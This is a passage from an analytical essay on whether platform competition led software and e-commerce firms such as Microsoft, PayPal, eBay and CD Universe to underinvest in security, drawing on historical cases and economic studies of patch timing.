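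About half of the original firms had closed or were unavailable by then, so the survivors may have been more careful from the start. The interviews are also only indirect evidence about security, which was not one of the nine topics in the interview guide described in *From Exotic to Mainstream* (Baskerville, Pries-Heje and Madsen, 2010). When managers talked about quality, they mostly meant defects and satisfied customers. Customers notice crashes, but they can be satisfied with a product that has guessable keys because the flaw doesn't affect how the product works until someone exploits it.

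The 2010 study also included 1999 interviews with three Danish firms, where time pressure affected everything and projects often began without a list of requirements. A project manager said clients came believing there was treasure buried in the web, and wanted "something new". A team in that position would have had trouble planning for attackers, because it did not yet know what the product would do or what data it would hold.

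MacCormack (2001), in *Product-Development Practices That Work*, found less conflict between speed and quality. Teams that released an early version to customers were no less productive than the others. Those that spent more on overall design, relative to programming and testing, made better products, and this accounted for more than 15 percent of the differences in quality. He had data on completed projects from only 17 of the 39 firms he surveyed, and he measured quality against competing products, so a product could score well in a market where every product was insecure. Still, his results suggest that firms could release early and do good work if they spent enough on design at the start.

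### ActiveX, Outlook and the web server

Microsoft's best-known weaknesses came from design choices that made its products more useful. ActiveX, which Microsoft added to Internet Explorer in 1996, let a web page install and run small Windows programs called controls. Developers could reuse their Windows knowledge, and a control could do almost anything an ordinary program could, so web pages could offer features such as video conferencing. A malicious control could therefore do almost anything to the user's computer. That year, the programmer Fred McLain demonstrated this with a control that shut down the computer and, on some machines, switched off the power.

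Netscape built Java, a rival to Microsoft's ActiveX, into Navigator 2.0. Java ran programs from the web inside a "sandbox", a restricted area that was supposed to keep them away from the user's files. Microsoft relied on signatures instead. Software companies signed their ActiveX controls, and the browser showed the user who had signed a control and asked whether to install it. In a 1997 debate on the Bugtraq security mailing list, Paul Leach of Microsoft acknowledged that ActiveX had no sandbox but argued that this didn't mean it had no security. Leach (1997), in *Re: Active X exploit*, added that controls ran automatically only if the user had already agreed to trust everything from the company that signed them.

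Dik (1997), in the same discussion, replied that an honest company could still make a mistake, and that an attacker could use a buffer overflow in a trusted control to take over the machine. Peter Coffee, a technology editor, described a similar problem from 2003. Microsoft had signed some controls that turned out to have security flaws, and a user who trusted everything Microsoft signed could end up reinstalling them. eWeek's *The Lame Blame of ActiveX* defended the system on the grounds that it supported signatures from the beginning and asked users before installing anything, but conceded that users had trouble understanding what a signature proved.

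Microsoft's managers knew that ActiveX was risky. In *IE Flaws Should Come as No Surprise*, Coffee (2004) quoted Charles Fitzgerald, manager of Microsoft's Java team, as telling developers in 1997 that "we never made the claim up front that ActiveX is intrinsically secure". Fitzgerald said that if they wanted security on the internet, they could unplug their computers. Another manager advised users not to take candy from strangers. Coffee chose these quotations to argue against ActiveX, but they show that Microsoft expected users to judge for themselves which programs were safe.

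Microsoft also had a reasonable case for the design. Hallam-Baker, who had criticised Netscape's work on SSL, wrote in December 1996 that Java's restrictions kept applets, small programs in web pages, from doing anything useful. Researchers also found several ways out of Java's sandbox that year, and one flaw let a hostile applet in any browser then available run any program on the victim's machine. A sandbox would have reduced the risk, but nobody had yet built one that worked reliably and gave developers enough freedom.

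Outlook, Microsoft's email program, had a similar weakness. Other programs could control it, so a business could write a short script to send out reports or schedule meetings. But if a user opened a script attached to an email, it ran with all the user's permissions and could tell Outlook to mail copies of itself to everyone in the address book. The Melissa virus spread through Outlook in March 1999, using a small program inside a Word document, and the ILOVEYOU worm did so in May 2000, using an attached script. Microsoft had known about this way of spreading for more than a year when, in June 2000, it released an update that blocked risky attachments and warned users when a program tried to read their address book. Gates later cited the Outlook changes as a good example of putting security first, but The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) countered that it had taken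 years of public humiliation to get them.

Microsoft included its web server, IIS, the software that sends pages to visitors' browsers, free with the server versions of Windows. This undercut a business that Netscape depended on for income. Installing Windows 2000 Server also installed IIS and switched it on, along with extra features that most websites never used. A company could set up a site quickly without finding and enabling each feature, but many owners did not know their machines were running a web server, so they had no reason to install patches for it. In 2001, the Code Red worm spread through a flaw in one of the extra features. Berger (2002), in *Lead Windows developer bugged by security*, quoted a consultant who was losing business because customers refused to use IIS.

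A finding in the antitrust case links a security weakness to the browser race more directly than any of these examples. The District Court concluded that Microsoft had mixed Internet Explorer's code into Windows 98 more thoroughly than any benefit to users justified, which made it easier for a virus that got in through the browser to reach the rest of the system. According to the court, Microsoft did this to stop PC makers and users from removing Internet Explorer in favour of Navigator. The court was judging competition and did not measure how many infections resulted. But here the race made the product less safe through a deliberate design choice, which another six months of testing would not have changed.

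### What the firms knew at the time

Some of these weaknesses had no good remedy in the mid-1990s. SSL 2 used a poor method for detecting altered messages, but HMAC, the method Wagner and Schneier recommended, was published only in 1996, after cryptographers had broken several earlier proposals. They found flaws even in version 3, which was designed after two years of public criticism. Programmers knew how to avoid any single buffer overflow, but had no practical way to find them all in a program with millions of lines. Berger reported in 2002 that Microsoft was starting to use new tools from its research laboratory that looked for errors while programmers were still writing the code. The head of a company that sold such tools, who stood to gain from the criticism, said Microsoft had long ignored the problem.

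Other fixes needed no new knowledge. Netscape could have copied published code for generating random numbers, and Microsoft could have shipped IIS switched off. ActiveX falls in between, because Microsoft understood the risk and accepted it in return for more capable web pages, which left users bearing most of the risk.

Microsoft's executives later acknowledged that security had come second. In the January 2002 memo that began the company's shift toward security, Gates wrote that it had attracted users "by adding new features and functionality" and by making its products easy to extend. He told employees to choose security from then on when it conflicted with adding features. *Microsoft Says Security Emphasis is Paradigm Shift* (Migliore, 2002) quoted Brian Valentine, who ran Windows development, as saying that the original focus had been "getting people on the network, not keeping people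 off it".

These admissions are good evidence of Microsoft's priorities, since executives seldom volunteer that their products are unsafe. But Gates and Valentine also had something to gain. Admitting past neglect made the new policy look better, and Valentine was promoting a new version of Windows. Neither man said that fear of a rival had caused the neglect. Gates said the company had thought customers wanted features, and it might have thought so without any competition.

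Michael Cherry, an analyst who followed Microsoft, gave Berger another reason. A few years earlier, he said, employees who weren't working on login didn't worry about security because "the risk wasn't worth the effort". Valentine said that early attackers had mostly wanted glory and had not disrupted business, whereas Code Red and Nimda shut companies' systems down. Eugene Spafford, a security specialist outside Microsoft, said in Purdue University's *Purdue expert says Microsoft shift just first step to information security* (2002) that he and his colleagues had been trying to warn the public of the danger for more than a decade.

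Some people inside Microsoft also pressed for repairs. A former member of its Security Response Center, which handled reported flaws, said in BetaNews' *10 years after Bill Gates' Trustworthy Computing memo* (2012) that product groups often resisted. They did so often enough that the team kept a list of their usual excuses, such as "No one's found it so far, no one's going to find it". This is one person's recollection a decade later, but it shows managers leaving known flaws unrepaired. The excuses were about how unlikely an attack was, and did not mention competitors or deadlines.

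## Did online shops, auction sites and payment firms neglect security too?

Microsoft could leave known weaknesses in its products for years because most of the damage fell on its customers and strangers. Firms that sold goods or moved money online competed just as hard for users in the same boom, but some of them had to pay for their own failures. PayPal covered almost every fraudulent payment it let through, while eBay covered little of what its users lost to dishonest sellers. The music shop CD Universe lost customers' card numbers, which thieves could then use at other people's expense.

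### PayPal's race and its losses

Confinity launched PayPal in October 1999 as a free way to send money by email. X.com, founded by Elon Musk, ran a similar service from the same street in Palo Alto, and both spread fastest among eBay's buyers and sellers. eBay had bought its own payment service, Billpoint, in May 1999. In *PayPal*, a podcast from Sequoia Capital, which had invested in X.com, the author Jimmy Soni describes a birthday cake at Confinity with "Die X.com, die" written in the frosting.

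PayPal made joining as easy as it could. A new user gave a name, a street address and an email address, and could collect $5 to $10 for signing up and the same again for each friend who joined. According to PayPal's *Form 10-K* (2002), its annual report to American securities regulators, the service had 10,000 users in December 1999 and 1 million by mid-April 2000. Confinity and X.com merged at the end of March 2000, when competing with each other was using up both firms' cash and investors were becoming harder to find.

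Confinity's founders, Max Levchin and Peter Thiel, had not planned for charge-backs. When a cardholder disputes a payment, the bank that issued the card takes the money back from the business that accepted it. In Stanford eCorner's *Coping with Fraud* (2004), a recorded talk, Levchin said somebody had warned them that charge-backs would drown them. Their reaction was "What's a charge-back? We never heard of this". None arrived for six months, and they concluded that people were basically good. But the first charge-backs usually take about that long, because cardholders have to receive a statement and then have time to dispute it. By the time PayPal had any evidence of fraud, it had about a million accounts.

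Thieves entered a stolen card number, charged $200 or $300 to it, moved the money through other PayPal accounts and withdrew it. Programs could repeat this thousands of times. When the real cardholders complained, the banks reversed the payments, but PayPal had already paid out the money. Its contracts made it responsible for every charge-back unless it had the cardholder's physical signature, which an online service rarely has.

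Levchin said in the talk that PayPal was losing about $12 million a month to fraud in June 2000, and Soni put it at over $10 million a month. The company's accounts show much less. PayPal set aside $5.1 million for fraud and disputed payments in its worst quarter of 2000, or about $1.7 million a month. The unauthorized and disputed payments it reported for the whole year came to about $14 million before recoveries, little more than one month at Levchin's rate. He may have been remembering the company's total spending, which was about $11.6 million a month that spring, excluding accounting charges for the merger and share options.

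| Quarter | Set aside for losses | Share of all payments | Payments funded by card | Accounts with a verified bank account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apr–Jun 2000 | $2.6 million | 1.04% | 81% | 2% |
| Jul–Sep 2000 | $5.1 million | 1.21% | 74% | 21% |
| Oct–Dec 2000 | $3.3 million | 0.61% | 57% | 25% |
| Jan–Mar 2001 | $3.1 million | 0.48% | 49% | 27% |
| Apr–Jun 2001 | $2.4 million | 0.33% | 51% | 29% |
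| Jul–Sep 2001 | $4.2 million | 0.45% | 53% | 29% |
| Oct–Dec 2001 | $5.1 million | 0.42% | 52% | 26% |

Even the smaller figures were serious for a company that had $2.3 million in revenue in its worst quarter for fraud. MasterCard fined PayPal early in 2001 for excessive charge-backs in the second half of 2000, and Levchin said Visa at one point had the right to stop PayPal from taking cards at all.

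### How PayPal cut the losses

In the summer of 2000 PayPal moved every engineer onto fraud, according to Roelof Botha, who worked there. One problem was programs that opened accounts automatically. Levchin wanted each new user to solve a puzzle that would stop these programs without putting people off. An engineer, David Gausebeck, suggested asking users to retype distorted letters from an image, which people could read easily and computers could not. Levchin bought every text-reading program he could find in a local electronics shop and confirmed that none could read the letters. This was one of the first commercial uses of what is now called a CAPTCHA.

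Levchin recalled that the rate of new accounts fell by half once the test was running, which he took as proof that half had been fraudulent. Some of the missing accounts could have belonged to honest people who gave up. But new accounts did not fall nearly that much in any quarter the company reported, so the test probably cut short a burst of automated sign-ups without much harming ordinary growth. A fraudster who had been emailing Levchin to boast about beating each new defence sent him an obscenity instead, which is a better sign that the test worked.

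A second measure checked that users owned the bank accounts they wanted to use. PayPal deposited two random amounts of less than a dollar in the account, and the user then entered the amounts on PayPal's site. For deposits of 12 cents and 35 cents, the user typed 1235. Only someone who could see the account's transactions would know the number. About 40,000 accounts had passed the check by the end of June 2000, and about 800,000 by the end of September. PayPal also had a commercial reason to verify bank accounts, because an average-sized card payment cost it more than a dollar to process and a bank transfer cost three cents.

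Two other systems monitored the payments themselves. IGOR looked for patterns in the links between accounts and payments, to limit losses once stolen money was inside PayPal. ILYA used the characteristics of accounts and payments to stop such money from entering or leaving. Levchin said PayPal could stop a suspicious payment and investigate it, and sometimes help the police find the thief. He kept the details secret because the tools were still in use in 2004. He also said the engineers had implemented hundreds of other ideas that didn't work.

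PayPal's loss rate halved between the third and fourth quarters of 2000, partly, as PayPal acknowledged, because customers were paying by bank transfer more often. Measured against card payments alone, where most of the fraud was, losses still fell by about a third. Levchin gave the rate as 0.27 percent in 2004, compared with an average of about 1 percent for online payments in 2001. But the amount of money lost kept growing with the business. PayPal set aside $6.9 million for losses in the first quarter of 2002, more than twice as much as a year earlier (PayPal, 2002).

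PayPal accepted some fraud to keep its service convenient. It told investors that it faced "an inherent trade-off between customer convenience and security". In June 2001 it raised the limit on card spending by new users who had not verified a bank account from $250 to $1,000, and warned that this might increase losses. The loss rate rose from 0.33 to 0.45 percent in the next quarter, though PayPal was also adding foreign customers, who could fund payments from outside PayPal only by card.

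Levchin wasn't sure whether PayPal's early carelessness was a mistake. He thought that perfect fraud prevention from the first day, such as making users fax in a driving licence, might have kept PayPal from growing as it did. PayPal's financial accounts lend him some support, since in 2000 fraud and disputes cost about $2 for each new user account, less than the $2.71 spent on bonuses. But the definition of underinvestment also covers harm that those figures leave out, including the trouble that the thefts caused cardholders and banks, and what the criminals did with the money. The founders also never weighed the costs before launching, since they did not know what a charge-back was.

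Bearing the losses therefore wasn't enough to make PayPal careful at the start, though it became careful once the losses came in. In the example of deciding whether to ship early, a firm that bore 80 percent of the harm waited, but only because it knew what the harm would be.

### eBay and other people's losses

eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar, worked on trust almost from the beginning. He launched the site in September 1995 and announced its Feedback Forum on 26 February 1996, in a letter that eBay has republished. There had been close to 10,000 auctions and only a few dozen complaints. But Omidyar was running the site alone in his spare time, and the complaints came to him. He asked users to praise and criticize one another in public instead. In Stanford eCorner's *What Did eBay Do Differently Early On to Ensure Success?* (2003), a speaker explained that the system came partly from Omidyar's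 "desire to get out of the middle", since he wanted the site to be profitable and didn't want to be rating users himself.

A positive comment added one point to an eBay user's score, a neutral one added nothing, and a negative one took a point away. eBay suspended anyone whose score fell to minus four. Later rules, described in eBay's *Form 10-K* (2002), allowed comments only on completed sales and stopped any one account from moving another's score by more than a point, however many comments it left. The system cost eBay very little. It let buyers see which sellers were safe and gave honest sellers a reason to stay honest, which no security review could have done for Microsoft, so Anderson's used-car problem was much less severe on eBay than in the software market.

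The cost of a fraud still fell on the buyer. eBay took a fee from the seller but never held the goods or the payment, so a buyer who posted a cheque and received nothing had to pursue the seller. Susan Grant of the National Consumers League complained in 1997 that auction sites "really don't take responsibility for the sales if they go bad". Wernick's *EBay Inc*, a company history, quotes her alongside eBay's reply that it had seen 27 disputes in a million transactions between May and August that year. That figure covers only what eBay counted as a dispute. If it was right, and the disputed sales were close to that spring's average of about $31, eBay could have refunded all 27 for less than $1,000.

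In 1999 New York City's consumer affairs department began investigating complaints of fraud on eBay, including forged sports memorabilia. Investigators bought a forged autograph of the baseball player Christy Mathewson for $699. It was unclear at the time whether eBay could be held legally responsible for its users, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EBay Faces N.Y. Probe Amid Fraud Complaints*. During the investigation eBay barred 12 sellers until it had adopted its own verification plans. It told the city that it was "exploring the possibility" of using outside experts to authenticate goods, and the city dropped the matter without a fine. That week eBay announced an optional service of this kind, which sellers would pay for. Its shares rose more than 14 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EBay Shares Surge as Firm Resolves Fraud Probe*.

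eBay grouped its protections under the name SafeHarbor. When it redesigned the site, it took each bidder through a checklist of them, including insurance, according to InternetNews' *eBay Launches Redesigned Site*. The standard cover was modest. PayPal (2007) described it as up to $200, less a $25 processing fee, so a buyer cheated of $31 would have got back $6. Rival sites offered similar protection. Insurance Journal (2000) reported that Yahoo had arranged insurance through Lloyd's of London before the Christmas season, with up to $250 for a cheated auction buyer, also less $25, and up to $3,000 for some buyers who used its direct payment service. A Yahoo producer called it another "layer of confidence" for shoppers. Here competition for users encouraged trust work, because buyers could compare one guarantee with another before they bid.

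In June 1999 eBay had a reliability problem. Its site crashed repeatedly, once for 22 hours, a few days before engineers were due to finish a backup system. eBay gave up $3 million to $5 million in listing fees, ran free auctions and set about hiring network experts and senior technology managers. Amazon and another rival reported more traffic while eBay was down. eBay (1998) had reported that its registered users rose from 340,000 to 1,265,000 in the first nine months of 1998, and that sales and marketing took 36 percent of revenue, up from 19 percent a year earlier.

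eBay's responses to fraud and to the crashes are the nearest thing here to a comparison within one firm. The crashes cost it fees immediately and sent customers to rivals, and it spent millions putting things right. Fraud mostly cost buyers, and eBay answered it with measures that other people operated or paid for, plus small insurance payments. The two problems also differed in scale. A crash stopped every sale on the site, while fraud affected a small share of them, so eBay might have reacted more strongly to the crashes even if it had covered every cheated buyer in full.

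PayPal went further in the autumn of 2001, promising full refunds to buyers who received nothing from a verified seller, according to *PayPal Inc*, a company history. By then it could use sellers' payments to judge which of them were risky. eBay bought PayPal in 2002, and in 2007 it moved buyer protection to PayPal and stopped protecting buyers who paid in other ways.

### The shop that kept its customers' card numbers

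Netscape's encryption protected a card number on its way to a shop, but not after it arrived. On 25 December 1999 somebody using the name Maxus began giving away card numbers stolen from CD Universe, with names and addresses. He claimed to have more than 300,000 numbers and to have published some only after the shop refused to pay him $100,000. CBS News' *Hacker Posts Credit Cards* gives the ransom as $300,000. According to a counter on his site, visitors had taken more than 25,000 numbers by the time it went offline on 9 January.

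Maxus told reporters that he had broken in through ICVerify, a program for processing card payments, according to InternetNews' *Failed Blackmail Attempt Leads to Credit Card Theft*. E-Commerce Times reported that the program's maker, CyberCash, denied that CD Universe used it on its website, and nobody outside the case could tell what had gone wrong. Six months later the authorities had not found the thief, and *CD Universe evidence compromised* (Brunker and Sullivan, 2000) reported that investigators had handled the electronic evidence so badly that a prosecution was unlikely.

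The shop's everyday handling of card numbers is better evidence of neglect. As late as that December, it was emailing customers unencrypted order confirmations that contained their complete card numbers and addresses, according to InternetNews' *Recent CDuniverse Breach Wasn’t Company’s First*. Leaving them out would have cost almost nothing. The size of the theft also suggests neglect. Time's *Extortion on the Internet* puts the shop's customers since 1996 at just over 300,000, so if Maxus was telling the truth, CD Universe had kept the card details of nearly everyone who had ever bought from it. Storing them saved regular customers some typing, but it also meant that one thief could take them all.

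Many people then shared the loss. Cardholders did not have to pay for purchases they hadn't made. Their banks reversed the charges and took the money back from the business that had accepted the card. If a thief used a CD Universe customer's number at another online shop, that shop would normally lose both the goods and the payment, though it had done nothing to expose the number. PayPal was in the same position when criminals used card numbers stolen elsewhere on its service. Card issuers paid to replace the cards. Discover cancelled about 10,000 accounts and sent out new cards, leaving customers unable to use those accounts until the cards arrived.

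CD Universe might still have had to pay something. Anita Boomstein, a lawyer specializing in online commerce, told InternetNews that if the shop had been slow to warn its customers, the card issuers would recover the cost of any fraud from it. They would have had to show which frauds came from this theft, though, and nothing in a stolen card number identifies where it was stolen. Maxus said he had told the shop more than a month before the story broke, and the company wouldn't say when it had found out. When it emailed its customers, it suggested that they watch for suspicious charges but didn't suggest that they cancel their cards. It brought in security specialists on 10 January, after the thefts had become national news, according to CNN's *Rebuffed Internet extortionist posts stolen credit card data* (2000).

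### Did firms act faster when the losses were their own?

The three companies broadly fit the liability argument that the disputes over cash machines illustrate. PayPal bore its losses and spent heavily to cut them, eBay bore few of its users' losses and spent little, and CD Universe seems to have acted mainly after the theft became public. But three companies are a small sample, and they differed in much more than who bore the losses.

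PayPal could measure its fraud losses. Every charge-back came with an amount and a date, so its engineers could see within a few months whether a new defence had worked. Shops got no such count of stolen card numbers, because thieves copied the numbers and left the originals in place. CD Universe's customers might never have heard of the theft if the thief had sold the numbers quietly instead of demanding a ransom. Browser flaws are even harder to count. PayPal might therefore have done better than shops and browser makers even under rules that made all three pay for security failures.

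The timing at PayPal is also hard to interpret, because several things changed at once. Charge-backs began to arrive in the spring of 2000, just after the merger had removed its closest rival and while venture capital was drying up. By July, about 2 million eBay listings accepted PayPal, five times as many as accepted Billpoint. Its lead meant it could risk annoying new users with a puzzle, and the shortage of funding put pressure on it to stop losing money. Either would have encouraged a crackdown. PayPal's managers attributed the crackdown to the losses themselves, but they gave that account after the company had beaten its rivals.

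Other payment firms had the same reason to fight fraud and failed. PayPal believed that several competitors had closed or cut back largely because of it. Levchin went further, saying that criminals had become so good at stealing that they wiped out all of PayPal's competitors, letting it raise prices without losing customers. He exaggerated, since PayPal still listed Yahoo, Citigroup and eBay's own service as rivals in 2002. But fraud does seem to have removed firms that grew quickly and couldn't control it, so PayPal, as a survivor, is not a typical case. Paying for its own losses gave a firm a motive to fight fraud, but it also needed engineers who could solve the problem and enough money to last until they did.

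The rules on card fraud also gave an ordinary shop more reason to check incoming orders than to protect the card numbers it stored. A shop that accepted a stolen card bore the loss itself, but if thieves copied its stored numbers, most of the fraud would happen in other shops. A manager could therefore sensibly spend money on checking orders and neglect the stored numbers, whether or not the shop faced competition.

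## Was competition the cause?

Separating the effect of competition from the other explanations requires comparing similar firms that faced different amounts of it. Two studies come close to this comparison. Both measured how long software firms took to publish a patch after learning of a flaw, and they reached opposite conclusions.

Arora, Forman and colleagues (2005), in *Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release*, compared flaws shared by many firms' products with flaws that affected only one or two firms, to see whether a firm released its patch sooner when others had the same problem to fix. If another affected firm sells a similar product, customers can compare the two and may punish the slower one. The researchers estimated that this brought a patch forward by 52 days on average. An affected firm in a different business also exerts some pressure, because its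 patch shows attackers where the flaw is while other firms' customers are still exposed. They estimated that this threat brought a patch forward by 24 days.

The version Arora and colleagues published in 2010 kept this design and again found that both direct rivals and firms in other markets affected how soon a patch came out. But the number of firms that share a flaw isn't random. A flaw in widely used code may be better known or more serious than most, and one firm's repair may show the others how to make theirs. Either would speed up patches even if no firm feared losing customers. The 2005 version also found that a firm with 10 percent higher sales of a product patched it about 2.5 days sooner, which fits the earlier point that a patch costs about the same to write however many customers receive it.

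### Fewer rivals, faster patches

Arora's group covered many kinds of software from 2000 to 2003. Jo (2017), in *The effect of competition intensity on software security*, studied only the web browser market, from 2007 to 2016, and began with a model of how browser makers compete.

In the model, browsers are free and everyone uses one. A firm earns an amount *a* from each user, for example through advertising. Some users are loyal and never switch, and *B* is their share of the market. The rest divide themselves among the browsers in proportion to how secure each one is, so if one of two browsers is twice as secure as the other, it gets two-thirds of them. Reaching a security level *s* costs a firm *φs*²/2, where *φ* is a number that sets how expensive security is. Each further improvement therefore costs more than the last. A firm keeps improving its browser until the users it would gain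 are worth no more than the extra cost. With *n* identical firms, they all stop at

*s* = √[(1 − *B*) × (*a*/*φ*) × (*n* − 1)/*n*²]

The table gives the result when *a*/*φ* is 1.

| Number of firms | Security if no users are loyal | Security if half are loyal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.33 | 0.23 |

A monopolist spends nothing on security because its users have nowhere else to go. Adding one rival greatly increases security. Each further rival lowers it a little, because one firm's improvement is then a smaller part of the total and attracts fewer users. Loyal users lower security for everyone because they leave fewer people to win over.

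Jo's model leaves out most of what made the early web a race. Its firms choose their security at the same time, so none can be first, and its users don't care how many other people use the same browser. The part of the model closest to Anderson's argument is *B*. Firms in a platform race want users who will find it hard to leave, and in Jo's model, firms have less reason to protect users when the market is full of such people.

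Jo then tested the model on 586 flaws that outside researchers had reported to browser makers through three programs. The programs recorded when they told the browser maker about each flaw, so Jo could count the days until it was patched, about 100 on average. Patches came about 5 days sooner when one fewer firm was competing. Jo (2024), in *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security*, repeated the analysis with data from 2009 to 2018 and reached the same conclusion.

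Five days in a hundred is a small effect, and other factors mattered more. Mozilla, the non-profit that makes the Firefox browser, patched about 25 days faster than Microsoft. Patches came about 49 days sooner when the flaw became public on the program's normal schedule.

For the most popular browsers, competition appears to speed up patching. Jo's estimates imply that losing a rival made most firms' patches about 7 percent faster, but made patches about 21 percent slower for a browser with at least 40 percent of the market. Arora's group would have expected that slowdown. However, the estimate of the slowdown rests on only about 76 flaws and was statistically significant in only one of the two methods Jo used.

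The sample also overrepresents Microsoft's Internet Explorer, which accounted for 441 of the 586 flaws but only 29 percent of all browser flaws in the American government's database for those years. Jo's results therefore mostly describe Microsoft. Jo also measured competition only once a quarter, so the 586 flaws share at most 40 values of it. Jo allowed for a steady trend over time, but if Microsoft reorganised its security staff in the same year that a small browser disappeared, Jo could have mistaken the effect of one for the effect of the other.

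### What customers can see

de Cornière and Taylor (2024), in *A Model of Information Security and Competition*, called the evidence on security and market structure scant and mixed. They argued that the effect of competition depends on how firms make their money.

In one model, two firms compete and hackers prefer large targets, so each new customer makes a product slightly more dangerous for its other customers. This gives firms less to gain from cutting prices. If a firm makes its product safer, this effect weakens, and both firms cut their prices and earn less. Firms that charge for their products therefore hold back on security.

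When every cost and loss in the model is set to 1, the best overall outcome is for each firm to fix 60 percent of its weaknesses. Two firms that charge for their products fix 40 percent if none of their customers can judge security, but only 33 percent if all of them can, because customers who notice danger also make price cuts less worthwhile. A monopolist does better than two competing firms in this part of the model because it can charge customers for the safety it provides.

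Firms that give their products away and earn money from advertising have no price to protect. They offer more security to attract customers who can judge it, and may even spend too much on it. But if no customers can judge security, competition for users has no effect on it, and each firm considers only its own losses. With the same numbers, each firm then fixes 50 percent of its weaknesses.

Microsoft gave Internet Explorer away, so it was closer to the second kind of firm, although it wanted browser users mainly to protect Windows. Very few people in 1996 could have compared the security of two browsers, so competition could have improved only what users noticed, such as new features and speed.

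This may also explain why Arora's group found such a large benefit from competition. They studied flaws that several firms had to repair at about the same time, and anyone could look up which firm had published its patch first. Customers couldn't compare how many flaws each firm had left undiscovered. Competition may improve what customers can see while making firms neglect the rest.

Neither study measured how secure a product was when it first went on sale. A race might make products less secure at release and still speed up repairs, as in the "sell first, fix later" model of Arora and colleagues. A study of patch times would have counted Netscape as one of the more careful firms, because it quickly fixed the flaw that made its keys guessable.

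### Did Microsoft neglect security because it had won?

*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) blamed monopoly for poor computer security. It pointed out that Windows made up 94 percent of the systems sold to American consumers in 2002, so a worm that could infect one PC could infect nearly all of them. A farmer who plants a single crop takes the same risk with disease. Patches gave limited protection because people didn't install them. Microsoft had issued 39 in 2003 by mid-September, more than one a week, and the Slammer worm spread through a flaw that Microsoft had patched six months earlier.

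If every computer has the same flaw, total harm (*H*) is much larger, so the best level of security spending is higher too. Microsoft's own losses (*F*) grew much less, because most customers could not easily leave Windows. Dominance can therefore make an ordinary amount of security work a serious underinvestment, even if Microsoft's programmers were no more careless than others.

Geer and his co-authors also argued that Microsoft's methods of keeping customers created more flaws. Engineers usually try to build software from separate parts with simple connections, so they can check or replace one part without disturbing the others. According to the report, Microsoft did this in its own development work but tied its finished products together with complicated, undocumented connections that competitors could not use. Apple had built its Safari browser as an easily replaced component, and got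 the same benefits without such complicated connections. The District Court had reached a similar conclusion about the way Microsoft merged Internet Explorer into Windows 98.

Their estimate of the damage was much weaker. They put Microsoft's operating systems at four to six times as much code as competing ones. Using the rule of thumb that complexity grows with the square of the amount of code, they concluded that Windows should be assumed to have 15 to 35 times as many flaws. They did not count the flaws, and if flaws grew in proportion to the amount of code, the figure would be four to six. Jo's figures for browsers show nothing like a fifteenfold gap. From 2007 to 2016 the government database listed 1,086 flaws in Internet Explorer, 1,148 in Google's Chrome and 898 in Firefox. However, Microsoft had changed its methods by then, and such counts also depend on how hard people look for flaws.

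The trade group that published the report had an interest in its argument. *CCIA Microsoft report*, a critical commentary from the time, noted that the group's members included AOL, Sun and Oracle. All three competed with Microsoft, and AOL had bought Netscape. The group said that the specialists had reached their conclusions independently.

One passage in the report supports the race explanation. It accuses Microsoft of "shipping software at the earliest conceivable moment" and notes that the company had recently begun to delay products for security reasons. It treats the delays as an admission of monopoly power, since a firm with serious rivals would still have had to ship on time. If that is right, a monopolist can be more careful than a firm in a race because it is under less pressure to ship.

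The timing doesn't fit this explanation well. Windows had faced little competition on PCs since IBM gave up on OS/2 in 1996, yet Microsoft took until 2002 to make security a priority. It was still competing in browsers for part of that time, and in web servers for all of it. But the Melissa virus of 1999 spread through documents in Word, which by then dominated its market. Microsoft had designed Word's built-in programming language when Word still had strong competitors, but it could have restricted the feature after they faded. Microsoft seems to have been about as careless in markets it dominated as in those where it still faced strong competition.

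Microsoft bore so little of the harm that it belongs near the top row of the earlier example, among firms that ship early with or without a competitor.

Internet Explorer's later history is a rough test of what happens when a race ends and starts again. Microsoft released version 6 in 2001, when it had nearly won the browser market, and did not release version 7 until October 2006. By then Firefox, whose version 1.0 came out in November 2004, had begun taking users from Internet Explorer. The five-year gap and the new release after a competitor appeared roughly match what Jo's model predicts for a market that goes from one firm to two.

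Microsoft's response to Firefox is weaker evidence that competition improved security than that it led to new features. Microsoft had already tightened Internet Explorer's protections in a free Windows XP update in August 2004, three months before Firefox 1.0. By then it was making security changes across the whole company, and Firefox cannot have been the reason for all of them. Still, a firm that feared losing users to a safer browser would have had good reason to release a new version.

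### Insecure software without a race

Some of the same mistakes appeared before any platform race began. The Morris worm of November 1988 attacked computers running versions of Unix, many of them at universities. It got in through a buffer overflow, easily guessed passwords, and a testing feature that developers had left switched on in the mail program. Much of this code came from the University of California, Berkeley, which was not competing for a mass market. Thirteen years later, Code Red spread through a feature that Microsoft had left switched on in IIS. People who trust the other users of a network build insecure software even without commercial pressure.

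Limited knowledge explains some bugs of the 1990s, but not the risky designs. The idea of building software from well-separated parts was already old. Geer and his co-authors traced it to Unix and to 1960s systems, including one that the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra described in 1968.

American export rules, rather than competition, caused another weakness, the short encryption keys in software sold abroad. Until about 2000 the rules generally limited the encryption that companies could export, so Netscape's international browser used 40-bit keys. There are about 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit keys, and a group of computers testing a million a second would try them all in about 13 days. Netscape had strong commercial reasons to sell the more secure American version everywhere. But the export rules did not cause the weaknesses in ActiveX, Outlook or IIS, or the separate problem of guessable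 keys, which affected American customers too.

Attackers' preferences can also make a successful firm look more negligent than it is. Hackers choose products with many users because one flaw gives them more victims. De Cornière and Taylor reported that one buyer of software flaws valued a flaw in Firefox about a fifth as highly as a similar one in Chrome, which had far more users. In their model, when one firm ends up large and the other small, the large firm spends more on security and still suffers more break-ins. The number of worms that hit Windows is therefore poor evidence that Microsoft spent little on preventing them.

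The effect of buyers' priorities is harder to separate from that of the race. Gates said Microsoft had added features because customers wanted them, and most customers probably did want video in a web page more than protection from an attack they had never heard of. A firm in a race has more reason than a monopolist to give them such features quickly, and less reason to spend money on anything they haven't asked for, so the two explanations largely describe the same decision.

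Governments could have created the demand for security that customers did not. Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues (2012) found in *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities* that software firms patched faster under pressure from legislation. If so, part of the underinvestment came from the lack of that pressure, which would have mattered just as much in a market without a race.

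### How much does the race explain?

The District Court's finding about Windows 98 is the clearest case of competition causing a security weakness, because the judge identified a particular decision and its motive. Microsoft was using one monopoly to win another market, however, so even this case is not purely about a race to be first.

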